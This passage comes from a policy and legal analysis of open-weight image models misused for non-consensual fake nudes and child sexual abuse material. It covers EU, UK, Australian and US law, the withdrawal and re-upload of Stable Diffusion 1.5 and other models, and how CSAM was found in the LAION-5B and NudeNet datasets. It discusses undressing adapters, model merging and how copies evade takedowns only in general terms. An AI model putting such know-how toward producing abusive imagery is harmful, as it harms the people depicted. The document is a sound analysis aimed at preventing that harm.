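Training an adapter takes far less compute than that. A home graphics card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than ten years to reach the threshold, and people train adapters in hours. Even a modifier who did reach it would have duties only for the modification, according to *EU Commission* (2025) by the law firm Orrick. Orrick also suggests that original providers consider adding licence terms, for example to get information about how modified versions perform. A releaser could learn more about its derivatives this way, at least from people who comply with the licence.

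The threshold determines who has the duties of a general-purpose model provider, such as preparing documentation, but not who has put a banned system on the market. On that question, Koever reports that a deliberately modified open model, such as one with its safeguards removed, counts as a new system for which the modifier is liable. The closest rule in the amended Act is Article 25, under which the original provider of a specific system stops being its provider in certain cases where someone else changes it. But Article 25 covers high-risk systems, a regulated category separate from banned ones, so Koever's conclusion has to rest on the general definition of a provider. This reading is sensible and agrees with Alexandersson's view that the maker of an undressing adapter is the provider of a banned system.

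Both writers may overestimate how many individuals the ban covers. Under the AI Act, supplying a system, whether paid or free, counts as making it available on the market only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives a model away to attract customers meets that condition, but a man who uploads one adapter out of spite may not, particularly if he earns nothing from it.

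The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Alexandersson writes that generating a fake nude on a home computer directly breaks the new ban, but that claim is hard to reconcile with this exemption. He also expects national criminal law to handle most such cases, which is more plausible. In Sweden, prosecutors could use offences such as defamation or unlawful breach of privacy.

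### Models and copies already in circulation

A ban on placing systems on the market may not cover systems released before it. The AI Act defines "placing on the market" as making a system available in the EU for the first time. Read strictly, that happens only once, so a developer could argue that its 2024 model was on the market long before the ban. But a requirement to correct reported misuse makes little sense unless a provider's conduct after release counts, since people can report misuse only after a system is out. Koever notes that companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems, which implies that the ban applies to products already on offer. It would be harder to apply to a model whose developer had stopped offering it before that date.

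Developers can't correct copies that people already hold, so correction has to mean steps such as replacing the official file with a safer version and asking hosts to remove the adapter that caused the complaint. The regulation allows authorities to have a system withdrawn or recalled from the market, but an order against the developer wouldn't reach existing copies either.

### Fines and enforcement

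Most providers that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower, as *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore pay at most €700,000, while a company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million. "Small mid-caps", which have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category, get the lower limit for some breaches of the AI Act but not for this one.

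Which authority enforces the law depends on who built the model and the system based on it. The EU's AI Office has sole responsibility when the same company developed both a general-purpose model and the system, with a few exceptions. It is also responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other cases. If Black Forest Labs ran a public image generator on Flux, the AI Office would normally supervise it, but a national authority would handle a nudifier that somebody else had built on Flux. In Germany, that authority is the Federal Network Agency. Koever reports that the agency has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work.

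A national authority that suspects a breach in the AI Office's area of responsibility can ask the office to act. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will, and a victim's images can keep spreading in that time. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, individuals and organisations can also submit complaints or enforce the bans directly in court, so they don't have to wait for an authority to notice. During an investigation, the AI Office can order a company to explain its system and keep relevant documents. It can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. A releaser could end a case this way by promising, for example, to set up a reporting channel and release a safer replacement model.

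Shultz and colleagues note that neither the AI Act changes nor the EU's older laws on online platforms and data protection set a deadline for removing a victim's image. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that about one in six of the women appeared in deepfake pornography or had some association with it, a broad category that includes pages linking a politician's biography to a nudifier. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

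### The British offences

Britain uses criminal law and focuses on tools made for abuse. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 created an offence of supplying AI tools for sexual deepfakes (Kingsley Napley, 2026). The offence, in section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, concerns "purported intimate images", the law's term for fake intimate images of adults.

When ministers proposed the offence, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) described it as covering anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a "thing" that a reasonable person would consider made or supplied for generating, or helping to generate, such images. "Thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the wording is broad enough to cover an adapter and avoids the EU's difficulty over whether weights are a system.

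The reasonable-person test makes it hard for an uploader to rely on a disclaimer. Even if an adapter's page says "for artistic use only", a court could also look at the adapter's name, the sample pictures and where the uploader offered it. People charged under section 66I have a defence if they prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A British company can also commit the offence through its actions abroad.

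A general image model is unlikely to fail this test, because a reasonable person would see that it has many uses. A report of misuse probably doesn't change that, since it doesn't change the model's purpose. The result might be different if someone packaged the same weights with an undressing adapter and advertised them on a forum for fake nudes, because the test also covers what a thing is *supplied* for. The offence therefore seems not to require a base developer to correct anything, provided the developer doesn't promote abuse.

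The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on section 66I and the three sections that follow it. The guidance can help an officer decide what to investigate, but because it is non-statutory, the courts will have to decide how far "made or supplied" extends.

According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, a separate offence covers anyone who adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The ban on possession is important for open-weight models because police can act against someone who has such a generator on a laptop even if they can't prove he has used or shared it. The definition of the images covers photographs, realistic fakes and some non-photographic images. People who work to prevent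 or investigate crime have a defence here too, and ministers can authorise suitable organisations to hold a generator for testing.

In England and Wales, it is also an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, unless the accused reasonably believed that the person had consented (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly). The offence covers private users, whom the EU's AI Act largely exempts.

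### Australia and the United States

Australia's industry standard for "designated internet services", which took effect in December 2024, has a specific category for platforms that distribute models. The standard requires these platforms to have terms of use against certain illegal material and to enforce them when they learn of a breach. The online safety regulator, eSafety, has used the standard in its dealings with Hugging Face. A company that breaks the standard can face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

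The standard concerns the most serious classes of material, including CSAM and terrorist content. Those classes generally don't include fake nudes of adults, so the standard may not cover an adapter trained to depict an adult woman. She would have to rely on Australia's laws about images. eSafety can order the removal of an intimate image within 24 hours, and Bailie reports that sending a sexually explicit deepfake carries up to six years in prison under federal law, or seven if the sender also created or altered it. Neither law requires the base model's developer to do anything.

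American federal law also concentrates on images. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, online platforms that mainly carry users' content must remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act covers AI-generated intimate images and makes it a crime to knowingly publish them without consent. But it applies to "visual depictions", and model weights don't depict anyone until somebody runs them. If an adapter's page on a hosting platform includes a fake nude as a sample, the person shown could have the image removed while the adapter stayed up.

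Some US states require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents, but these laws were written for a different kind of harm. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days. Its fullest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Thousands of fake nudes would not qualify, however many people reported them, though a very large cyberattack using a text model might.

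### One adapter under four sets of laws

In the earlier example, a man trained an adapter on a former colleague's pictures. She is an adult, and the fake nudes have now also spread to social media.

| | Adapter maker | Developer of the base model | Sites that host the adapter or images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | May be the provider of a banned system, but a hobbyist could fall outside the AI Act | Needs adequate safeguards and reasonable correction if the ban covers its release; an adapter may be too large a modification for this | Risk liability if they leave up content they know is illegal; no fixed deadline |
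| UK | Probably commits an offence by making and supplying the adapter | Probably commits no offence if it doesn't supply the model for abuse | Must remove images within 48 hours; a host that keeps supplying the adapter may risk prosecution |
| Australia | Commits an offence if he sends the images himself | Has no specific duty to respond | Must remove images within 24 hours if eSafety orders it; the model platform standard may not cover an adult |
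| US (federal) | Commits an offence if he publishes the images | Has no specific duty to respond | Must remove images within 48 hours of a valid request; may leave the adapter up |

Other laws could also apply, such as those on harassment, privacy or data protection. Some countries go further in punishing people who use the images. South Korea, for example, punishes possessing or watching sexual deepfakes with up to three years in prison, according to Bailie.

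Only the EU ban gives the woman's report much force against the base model's developer. Even under the ban, she would probably have to persuade an authority that the published weights count as a system and that an adapter isn't a significant technical modification. Her position would be stronger if the developer also ran a website where visitors could load the adapter. The website would clearly be a system, visitors wouldn't have to modify anything, and the developer could block the adapter the same day.

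The law would also be much stricter if the adapter depicted a 15-year-old. In Britain, anyone who possessed the adapter could be prosecuted if it counted as a generator of child abuse images. Australia's standard would cover the hosting platform, and the EU ban would apply regardless of consent. In the United States, however, the Take It Down Act would still give the girl no way to have the adapter itself removed.

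## Should the releaser withdraw the model, and does withdrawal work?

A releaser that learns of abuse can withdraw its model by removing its official copy from distribution, which takes minutes and needs nobody's permission. How much this achieves depends on how many other copies exist and who keeps offering them. In the best-documented case, Stable Diffusion 1.5, other people put the model back on the site it was withdrawn from within nine days. More than a year later, one copy alone was getting over two million downloads a month.

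### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came from research by Runway, a New York AI company, and a group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, with computing power supplied by Stability AI. Runway published the model on Hugging Face in October 2022, and Stability AI asked for its removal almost immediately. In a public thread called *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee said Stability AI had called the model a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for the "compute donation". Stability AI soon withdrew its request.

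That dispute was about ownership. However, one user in the thread suspected that Stability AI had been holding the model back until it could make explicit images harder to produce. Another user pointed out that the licence already gave everyone an "irrevocable" right to distribute copies. Runway could later stop offering the model, but it had no obvious copyright claim against people who re-uploaded it.

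In June 2023 Thorn, an American child-safety non-profit, and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thorn's later case study, *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, found that versions of the model were still the most popular means of generating CSAM in dark web communities. Thorn considers the model unusually risky for two reasons. Its training data contained CSAM, as Stanford's David Thiel discovered in December 2023. It had also learned from explicit pictures of adults and innocent pictures of children, and could combine the two.

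Thiel called for the withdrawal of such "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Two AI safety specialists, David Evan Harris and David Willner, asked the companies involved why people could still download the model. They reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) that the model, then nearly two years old, had over 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in a month, more than any other image generator there. A Hugging Face spokesperson did not directly answer their question, but recommended Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that suppresses inappropriate images.

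Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024, days after Harris contacted the company. This was 22 months after the model's release, 14 months after the first report of CSAM and eight months after Thiel's discovery. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that it no longer actively maintained. Thorn thinks Harris's outreach probably prompted the removal, but nobody has confirmed this.

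The timing and the disruption both support Thorn's guess. Diffusers, Hugging Face's widely used software for running image models, relied on Runway's page to work out how to load certain files. When the page disappeared, those files stopped loading for anyone without a saved copy, and Dhruv Nair, who works on Diffusers, posted a workaround. A company that had long planned to retire such a popular model would normally have warned developers who depended on it. Still, Runway may have planned the removal without telling anyone.

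### Who put it back, and who uses it now

The most popular copy on Hugging Face belongs to a single-member account set up for what its owner calls "legacy deprecated" Stable Diffusion models. The copy was up by 7 September 2024, when the owner last changed the main file. A company that makes image-generation software posted another copy around the time of the removal. Its archive page offered the original and a version half the size. A Hugging Face employee then submitted the weights to that archive in the format Diffusers uses.

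These people acted openly, and none of them seems to have been interested in abuse. The archive's description lists legacy testing and accessibility as the reasons for keeping the model available. Others have since copied these copies, and one re-upload from 2026 still carries a notice that it is a mirror not affiliated with Runway.

Hugging Face's page for the main copy showed 2.98 million monthly downloads in January 2025 and 2.36 million in November. Both figures are less than half the 6 million before the removal, but they are weak evidence that Runway more than halved the model's use. They cover only one copy, and newer models such as Flux were drawing users away anyway. Automated systems also inflate the counts because they often fetch a model again each time they start.

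The model also remained available elsewhere. Thorn found no sign that Civitai, GitHub or the people who had uploaded it there had taken similar action. More than a year after Thorn and Stanford had published evidence of misuse, Civitai told Harris and Willner that it didn't know what data the model was trained on and would remove it only if there was such evidence. In January 2026 Replicate, a company that runs models for customers, was still offering Stable Diffusion 1.5 at about 18 runs per dollar.

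Thorn's findings also suggest that most offenders weren't using the file Runway deleted. They preferred derivatives that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography. Each derivative has its own full set of weights, so it works without the original. Harris and Willner counted hundreds of derivatives on Civitai after the removal, and Runway couldn't affect them by changing its own page.

### Faster withdrawals and better explanations

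Runway was slow to withdraw its model and gave a reason unrelated to abuse. Other releasers have acted faster or been more candid about their reasons, but copies of their models survived too.

DeepNude, the early nudifier, ran on customers' own computers. The technology site Motherboard reported on it in June 2019, and its anonymous creator took it down a day later, saying that people were too likely to misuse it. The creator predicted that copies would spread, but did not want to be the one selling them. Copies did spread, and GitHub removed versions of the code that summer. According to the security firm Sensity, one version apparently powered the Telegram bot that Kapoor and colleagues cite.

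GPT-4chan was a text model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on an internet forum full of racist and misogynistic posts. He released it on 3 June 2022, after his bots had used it to write over 30,000 posts on the same forum, according to the online AI magazine The Gradient (2022). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, disliked the experiment but initially left the model up. He explained in the discussion thread *Decision to Post* that it could help researchers study hateful text and test existing benchmarks. Hugging Face had switched off the tool that let visitors try the model in a browser, so that using it took some effort.

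Critics in the thread replied that the model should be offline until Hugging Face had a way to restrict access. The company then rushed out a "gate", which makes users accept conditions before they can download a model. Delangue announced it on 7 June, four days after the release (Fortune, 2022). Soon afterwards Hugging Face disabled access altogether and put up a notice listing what it considered misuse. The model already had over 1,400 downloads, and several people were offering copies elsewhere. One had announced his copy in the same thread, in reply to someone who said he wanted the model for research and couldn't get through the gate.

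A team at Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, a family of text models, even faster. It published the models in April 2024 and took them down within about a day, explaining that it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Nobody had reported any abuse. Users who had already downloaded the weights put them back online, which the licence allowed.

By early 2026, Stability AI's own Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 were gone from Hugging Face as well. Their pages showed an error with no explanation, and users began advising each other to save any remaining copies. Microsoft's model catalogue still listed version 2.1 in March 2026, on its *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page.

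| Model | Trigger | Who acted, and how fast | Public reason | Copies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude (2019) | Press report | Creator, one day after the report | Misuse too likely | Yes, including a Telegram bot |
| GPT-4chan (2022) | Criticism from researchers | Host, restricted it after four days and disabled it soon after | Yes, a notice about misuse | Yes |
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | Missed safety test | Releaser, about one day after release | Yes, the missed test | Yes |
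| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2024) | Probably outreach over CSAM | Releaser, 14 months after the first report | "Planned deprecation" | Yes, with millions of downloads |
| Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 (by 2026) | Unknown | Apparently the releaser | None on the page | Yes |

The five cases in this table are a biased sample because they are all famous, and people copy models they have heard of. When a maker deletes an obscure adapter and nobody misses it, the deletion goes unreported. Withdrawal may work much better for obscure adapters than this table suggests, particularly if the maker deletes them before many people have found them.

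### What happened to retracted datasets

The closest thing to systematic evidence comes from datasets. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied what happened to two collections of images of people after their creators withdrew them in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces, and DukeMTMC came from cameras at Duke University. Critics had objected to how the creators of both gathered the images and what others used them for.

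Peng and colleagues searched for papers that cited either dataset or a derivative, and read a 20% sample to see which had used the data. In the sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, counting derivatives. Multiplying by five gives roughly 270 and 365 uses in all. They regard their results as lower bounds because they knew of no way to find every derivative and looked mainly at published research.

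Most of the later use of DukeMTMC was through derived datasets. Researchers could no longer find the original, but two derived datasets still contained its images. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) mentions an analysis that found DukeMTMC in more than 135 papers after its retraction, 116 of which used derived datasets. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still in circulation, along with five derived datasets and 20 code repositories offering models trained on it.

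Peng and colleagues write that retracting a dataset could work in two ways. It could make the data unavailable, or it could let researchers know that they should no longer use it. They think the creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC undermined the second by not explaining the retractions properly. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and left filler text on the website. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's research rules, but not through any official channel for the dataset. Researchers who came across a derived version could easily have missed that anything was wrong.

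The study shows that use continued, but not how much use the retractions prevented, since nobody knows how many papers would have appeared without them. There are also signs of a slower decline. Peng and colleagues had found 21 GitHub projects offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a search in December 2022 found only four still using the dataset. The two teams probably searched differently, so the real drop may be smaller, and it may have happened simply because researchers moved on to newer data.

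Researchers publish under their own names and need journals and conferences to accept their work, so a clear retraction should influence them more than it would influence a man making fake nudes at home. If even researchers carried on after a retraction, a notice withdrawing a model will do little by itself to stop abusers. But a notice may influence hosting platforms and software makers, which also have reputations to protect and supply most of the easy downloads.

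### Why copies survive

Someone who wants to keep a model needs only disk space. The full Stable Diffusion 1.5 file in the software maker's archive is 4.27 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The half-size version stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 and makes nearly identical pictures. Its bytes differ from the original's, so a host that blocks only exact copies of the original will miss it.

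Merged models are even harder to trace. In the simplest kind of merge, someone averages the weights of two models, so that each new weight is (w₁ + w₂)/2. The result is a complete model that runs without either of the originals, so deleting Runway's file has no effect on a merge made from it.

Adapters need their base model, so anyone with a collection of adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a reason to keep that model available, whether the adapters produce watercolours or images of real people. Withdrawing a popular base model therefore makes many harmless adapters useless unless someone re-uploads the model, which usually happens.

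Withdrawal also causes problems for software makers, because many tools download a model automatically from a web address and break when that address stops working. Ordinary repairs then send more people to copies of the model. After Runway's removal, a Hugging Face employee changed the default address in one such tool to the main copy, and a user asked ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to update code samples that relied on Runway's page. In 2025 a newcomer on Hugging Face's forum asked for help with the dead link and learned where to find the same files.

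Even when a large platform bans models, users tend to move them elsewhere. After Civitai banned models that reproduce real people's likenesses, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### What withdrawal can still do

Withdrawal mainly affects people who don't try very hard, such as someone who follows an old tutorial, finds an error page and gives up. Such people can do a lot of harm. Thorn describes children who use these tools to bully other children, and a teenager acting on impulse is more likely to be put off than an offender who has traded models for years. But withdrawal only stops them until they find another copy, through a search engine or with a stranger's help.

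Breaking default links could have a larger effect, because it reaches everyone who uses a tool without choosing a model. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, preserves a version of the Diffusers instructions in which one link leads to the main copy and another still leads to Runway's dead page. The maintainers had to replace the dead link, and the copy was the easiest choice. They might have chosen a safer model that worked in the same tools if Runway had offered them one before withdrawing its own. Runway did not do this, and a releaser can do it only if it has a replacement to offer.

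By withdrawing a model, a releaser can also tell other people to stop distributing it, but only if the releaser gives the reason. "Planned deprecation" suggests that a model is old, and re-uploading an old model for people who still need it looks like a public service. If Runway had announced that it was removing the model because offenders were using it to make CSAM, the software company and the Hugging Face employee would have had to decide whether to help distribute it anyway. Some people would still have done so, but their decision would have been harder to defend.

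Hugging Face did act against an apparent copy of LAION-5B, the source of the model's training data. LAION had taken the dataset offline and publicly cited safety reasons. Thorn later found what appeared to be a copy on Hugging Face and reported it, and Hugging Face disabled access after contacting the uploader. The cases differ because the dataset linked directly to illegal images, while it is disputed whether a model contains its training images. But LAION's public explanation and Thorn's specific report gave Hugging Face a much clearer basis for acting than Runway's statement did.

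Withdrawing a model ends the releaser's own contribution to its misuse. DeepNude's creator took this view and stopped selling the program, despite expecting others to share it. This is a good moral reason to withdraw a model, but withdrawal protects nobody if every would-be abuser gets a copy elsewhere. A company that cares about victims as well as its own record also has to ask how many people withdrawal will stop from getting the model.

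### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a model has 10,000 downloads a month, each by a different person, and 2% of them want it for abuse. All the numbers here are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. There are then 200 would-be abusers and 9,800 lawful users. The number of abusive acquisitions that a withdrawal prevents each month is

prevented = D × a × (1 − m)

where D is the number of downloads, a is the share of them that are abusive and m is the share of abusers who find a copy elsewhere. If 90% find one, the withdrawal prevents 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 20 acquisitions a month. Meanwhile 9,800 lawful users have to find another model or a copy, which is 490 people inconvenienced for each acquisition prevented.

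The two sides of that ratio aren't comparable, because most lawful users lose perhaps an hour, while a fake nude can follow someone for years. But withdrawal also displaces some people to other tools. If half of the 20 use another model or pay for a nudifier instead, the withdrawal stops only 10 people.

Speed matters because copies accumulate. Suppose abusers download a model 200 times a month. If the releaser withdraws it in the first week, when few mirrors exist and only 40% of abusers find one, it prevents 120 acquisitions a month, six times as many. A releaser that waits 14 months after the first report, as Runway did, also supplies abusers with 2,800 copies before acting.

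A successor model helps lawful users. If 95% of them can switch to a safer version that runs in the same tools, only 490 users a month lack an adequate replacement.

| Scenario | Abusers who find a copy | Abusive acquisitions prevented a month | Lawful users left without a good replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, no successor | 90% | 20 | 9,800 |
| Early, no successor | 40% | 120 | 9,800 |
| Late, with successor | 90% | 20 | 490 |
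| Early, with successor | 40% | 120 | 490 |

A successor may also reduce the share of abusers who find a copy, since lawful users maintain most of the mirrors and would have less need for them. The table leaves out this effect because there is no good basis for estimating it. The table also assumes that abusers can't use the successor instead, which depends on how well the releaser has built it. Copies of WizardLM-2 survived even though it was online for only about a day, so even a quick withdrawal of an eagerly awaited model may not achieve the table's figures for early withdrawal.

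Thorn recommends publishing how common abuse material is before and after a safeguard takes effect, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for Runway's removal of its model.

Withdrawing an adapter made to undress one woman is an easy decision because it inconveniences almost no lawful users. If a general model has been out for two years, withdrawal alone prevents little misuse. The case for withdrawal is much stronger when the unmodified model can produce CSAM, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 can. Thorn cites a consensus among several technology companies and child-safety groups that developers and hosts should take such models offline, at least until the models have safeguards. Runway was right to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it should have done so at least a year earlier, explained the real reason, and offered users a replacement.

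### Research access

A successor model may not meet the needs of some lawful users, including researchers. A scientist repeating an experiment from 2023 needs the exact weights it used, because a retrained model produces different pictures from the same prompt and settings. People who study how a model came to produce abusive material also need that model.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit that found misogynistic and pornographic material in LAION-400M, a forerunner of LAION-5B, opposes retraction partly because it makes a dataset's problems harder for outsiders to examine. It says that taking a dataset down is often "the path of least resistance" and does little about the underlying problems. The argument is strong for datasets, where outside auditors found the problems because they had access to the data. It is weaker for a model that offenders are using, since keeping it available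 to researchers also keeps it available to offenders.

Withdrawals have rarely hindered researchers much, because copies survived. But a withdrawal that stopped abusers would also stop researchers, so the more effective it is, the more the releaser needs to give researchers another way to get access. In the GPT-4chan thread, a doctor and safety researcher suggested borrowing a process from medicine, where scientists who want sensitive patient data describe their project and sign an agreement. For one well-known collection, they must also pass a course in research ethics.

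A releaser could keep the withdrawn weights and share them on similar terms, if the law allows it to hold them. Gating lets the releaser stop giving the model to strangers without ending legitimate research. The releaser could also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, so that scientists can state exactly which version they used even when the file is no longer public. Someone would have to read the applications, which is a modest amount of work for a company but may be too much for a hobbyist. A university or an archive could do it instead.

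## What should be disclosed about training data, and what follows if the data were illegal?

Someone deciding whether to keep using a model or trust its replacement needs to know what the developer trained it on. A provenance disclosure is a public account of where the training data came from and how the developer checked them. It matters most after misuse, when investigators want to know whether the model learned an abusive ability from illegal pictures, and hotlines want to know whose pictures they were. People who built on the model also need to know whether their own versions have the same problem.

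The images a model produces can't show whether it was trained on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) explains that a model can produce CSAM by combining what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children, even if its training data contained no CSAM. Until late 2023, anti-abuse researchers thought this was the only way models produced it, according to Fortune (2023).

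### How Thiel searched LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.85 billion images on the public web, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. It contains links, captions and automatic scores, such as how likely an image is to be explicit, but not the images. Developers who trained on it, including those behind Stable Diffusion, used the links to download the images.

People had suspected for years that some of the dataset's links led to abuse images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports that a user complained to Hugging Face about one entry in August 2022, and that an engineer on the dataset replied seven months later. Nobody had counted the images, partly because searching for them is a crime in many places.

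Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found a way to count them without looking at any. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, interviewed him about the method, which combined several kinds of search:

- **Perceptual hashes.** Thiel sent links that LAION had scored as probably explicit to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. It computes a fingerprint that survives resizing and small edits, and compares it with the fingerprints of known CSAM.
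- **Human checks.** Analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may legally view such images, examined the matches and threw out mistakes.
- **Nearest neighbours.** LAION-5B's images have embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a picture shows. Similar pictures have similar numbers, so Thiel could start from confirmed images and find hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
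- **A classifier.** Hash matching finds only images that someone has already catalogued. For the rest, software from Thorn estimated how likely each image was to be CSAM, and the Canadian analysts checked the highest scores.
- **Cryptographic hashes.** These fingerprints match only identical files, but they were already in the dataset's metadata, so Thiel could compare them with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports.

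Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second by default. Checking every entry at that speed would have taken 37 years, so he had to choose which entries to check.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, about one in every 1.8 million entries, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. He called the total a significant undercount because about 30% of the links he checked were already dead and the lists of known images are incomplete. He guessed that the real number could be two to five times higher.

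The count shows that anyone who had downloaded all the pictures almost certainly possessed CSAM. It is much weaker evidence about how Stable Diffusion became able to generate such material. Thiel accepted that the model could combine sexual content with children even without the illegal images, but thought those images probably had some influence on its output, especially where the same picture appeared many times. Measuring that influence would require training the same model with and without the images, which would be illegal in most countries.

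The exact influence of the pictures on the model may not matter much to the children in them. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre told 404 Media that an offender could use an adapter to make new images of a victim who is now an adult. Repeated copies of her pictures in the base model's training data could make her likeness easier to reproduce.

### The takedown and the cleaned version

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In its account of the clean-up, LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist rather than from Stanford, which had known for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION. He had reported the links to child-protection organisations, which was more urgent, but privately telling LAION would have taken little effort and could have ended downloads of the dataset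 earlier.

LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, after removing 2,236 suspect links. It matched its stored hashes against lists from partners, so its staff never had to open a link. The number of matches varied widely between lists. The Canadian centre's 14 million hashes produced 1,129 matches, the Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million produced 18, and Thiel's own list of 3,114 produced 1,714, with some overlap. A developer that had checked only the foundation's list could truthfully have said it had screened for known CSAM, but it would have missed more than 99% of these links.

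LAION calls its count of 2,236 links a strict upper bound, and many of the links were probably dead by then. But the bound covers only material LAION's partners knew about in July 2024, so it excludes abuse images that nobody had catalogued. It also excludes edited copies of known images, which exact hashes miss. The dataset is therefore more accurately described as "cleaned of known CSAM" than as "free of CSAM".

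LAION could do this check only because it had computed hashes for the whole dataset in early 2023 to stop people from tampering with the pictures behind the links. Other developers should keep such hashes too, because lists of known CSAM grow and a dataset that passes today may fail next year. LAION (2023) noted after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner that European law requires immediate deletion of CSAM. Keeping the hashes doesn't conflict with this duty, because nobody can turn a cryptographic hash back into an image.

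### What happens to models already trained on the data

Deleting a link from an index does not change a model that someone has already trained. Training spreads the influence of each picture across the weights, so the model has no separate entry to remove. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models, yet he knew of no host that had acted against them in the days after his report. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 only the day before the cleaned dataset appeared, and by then there were thousands of derivatives. LAION urged people who kept the old dataset to switch, but it could not make them.

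Training a new model on cleaned data doesn't change the old one. American regulators have sometimes made companies delete their models. By the end of 2023, the Federal Trade Commission had used this remedy, known as algorithmic disgorgement, in five cases over improperly obtained data, according to 404 Media. It works for a model kept on a company's own servers, but it wouldn't remove downloaded copies of open weights.

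Developers also have to make clear which models used the data, and their replies to Thiel's report disclosed different amounts. Google said that it had used LAION-400M, an earlier dataset, for its first Imagen research model, which it never released, and that later versions used no LAION data. Someone with a later Imagen model could tell from this that it had not been trained on LAION data. Stability AI said that it had trained its models on "a filtered subset" of LAION-5B and that Runway had released version 1.5. Without the filter or the list of links, outsiders couldn't tell how many of the 3,226 images each version had used.

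The right response to finding CSAM in training data depends on what the model can do. If a model trained on CSAM can generate sexual images of children, its developer should stop distributing it. A model that can't generate images poses a different problem, which the NudeNet dataset illustrates.

### Abuse images in a safety tool's training data

NudeNet, a dataset that researchers use to build nudity-detection software, contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be CSAM or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. There may be more such images in the dataset, because the review did not look for abuse images that were new to the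 centre.

Unlike LAION-5B, NudeNet contains the pictures themselves, so everyone who downloaded it received them. It had been available from a site for sharing academic data since June 2019, and the images were removed after the centre sent a notice. The centre found over 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier or model.

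Withdrawing the classifier would not protect anyone from new abuse images, because it can't generate images, and it may help others keep nudity off their platforms. The stronger duties are to delete the illegal pictures and warn the people who have copies. The classifier's maintainers should also retrain it on lawful data when they can, because the victims never agreed to this use either. Six years passed before anyone acted, and the centre recommends that distributors of datasets and models give users a way to report illegal content in them.

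### Amazon's million reports

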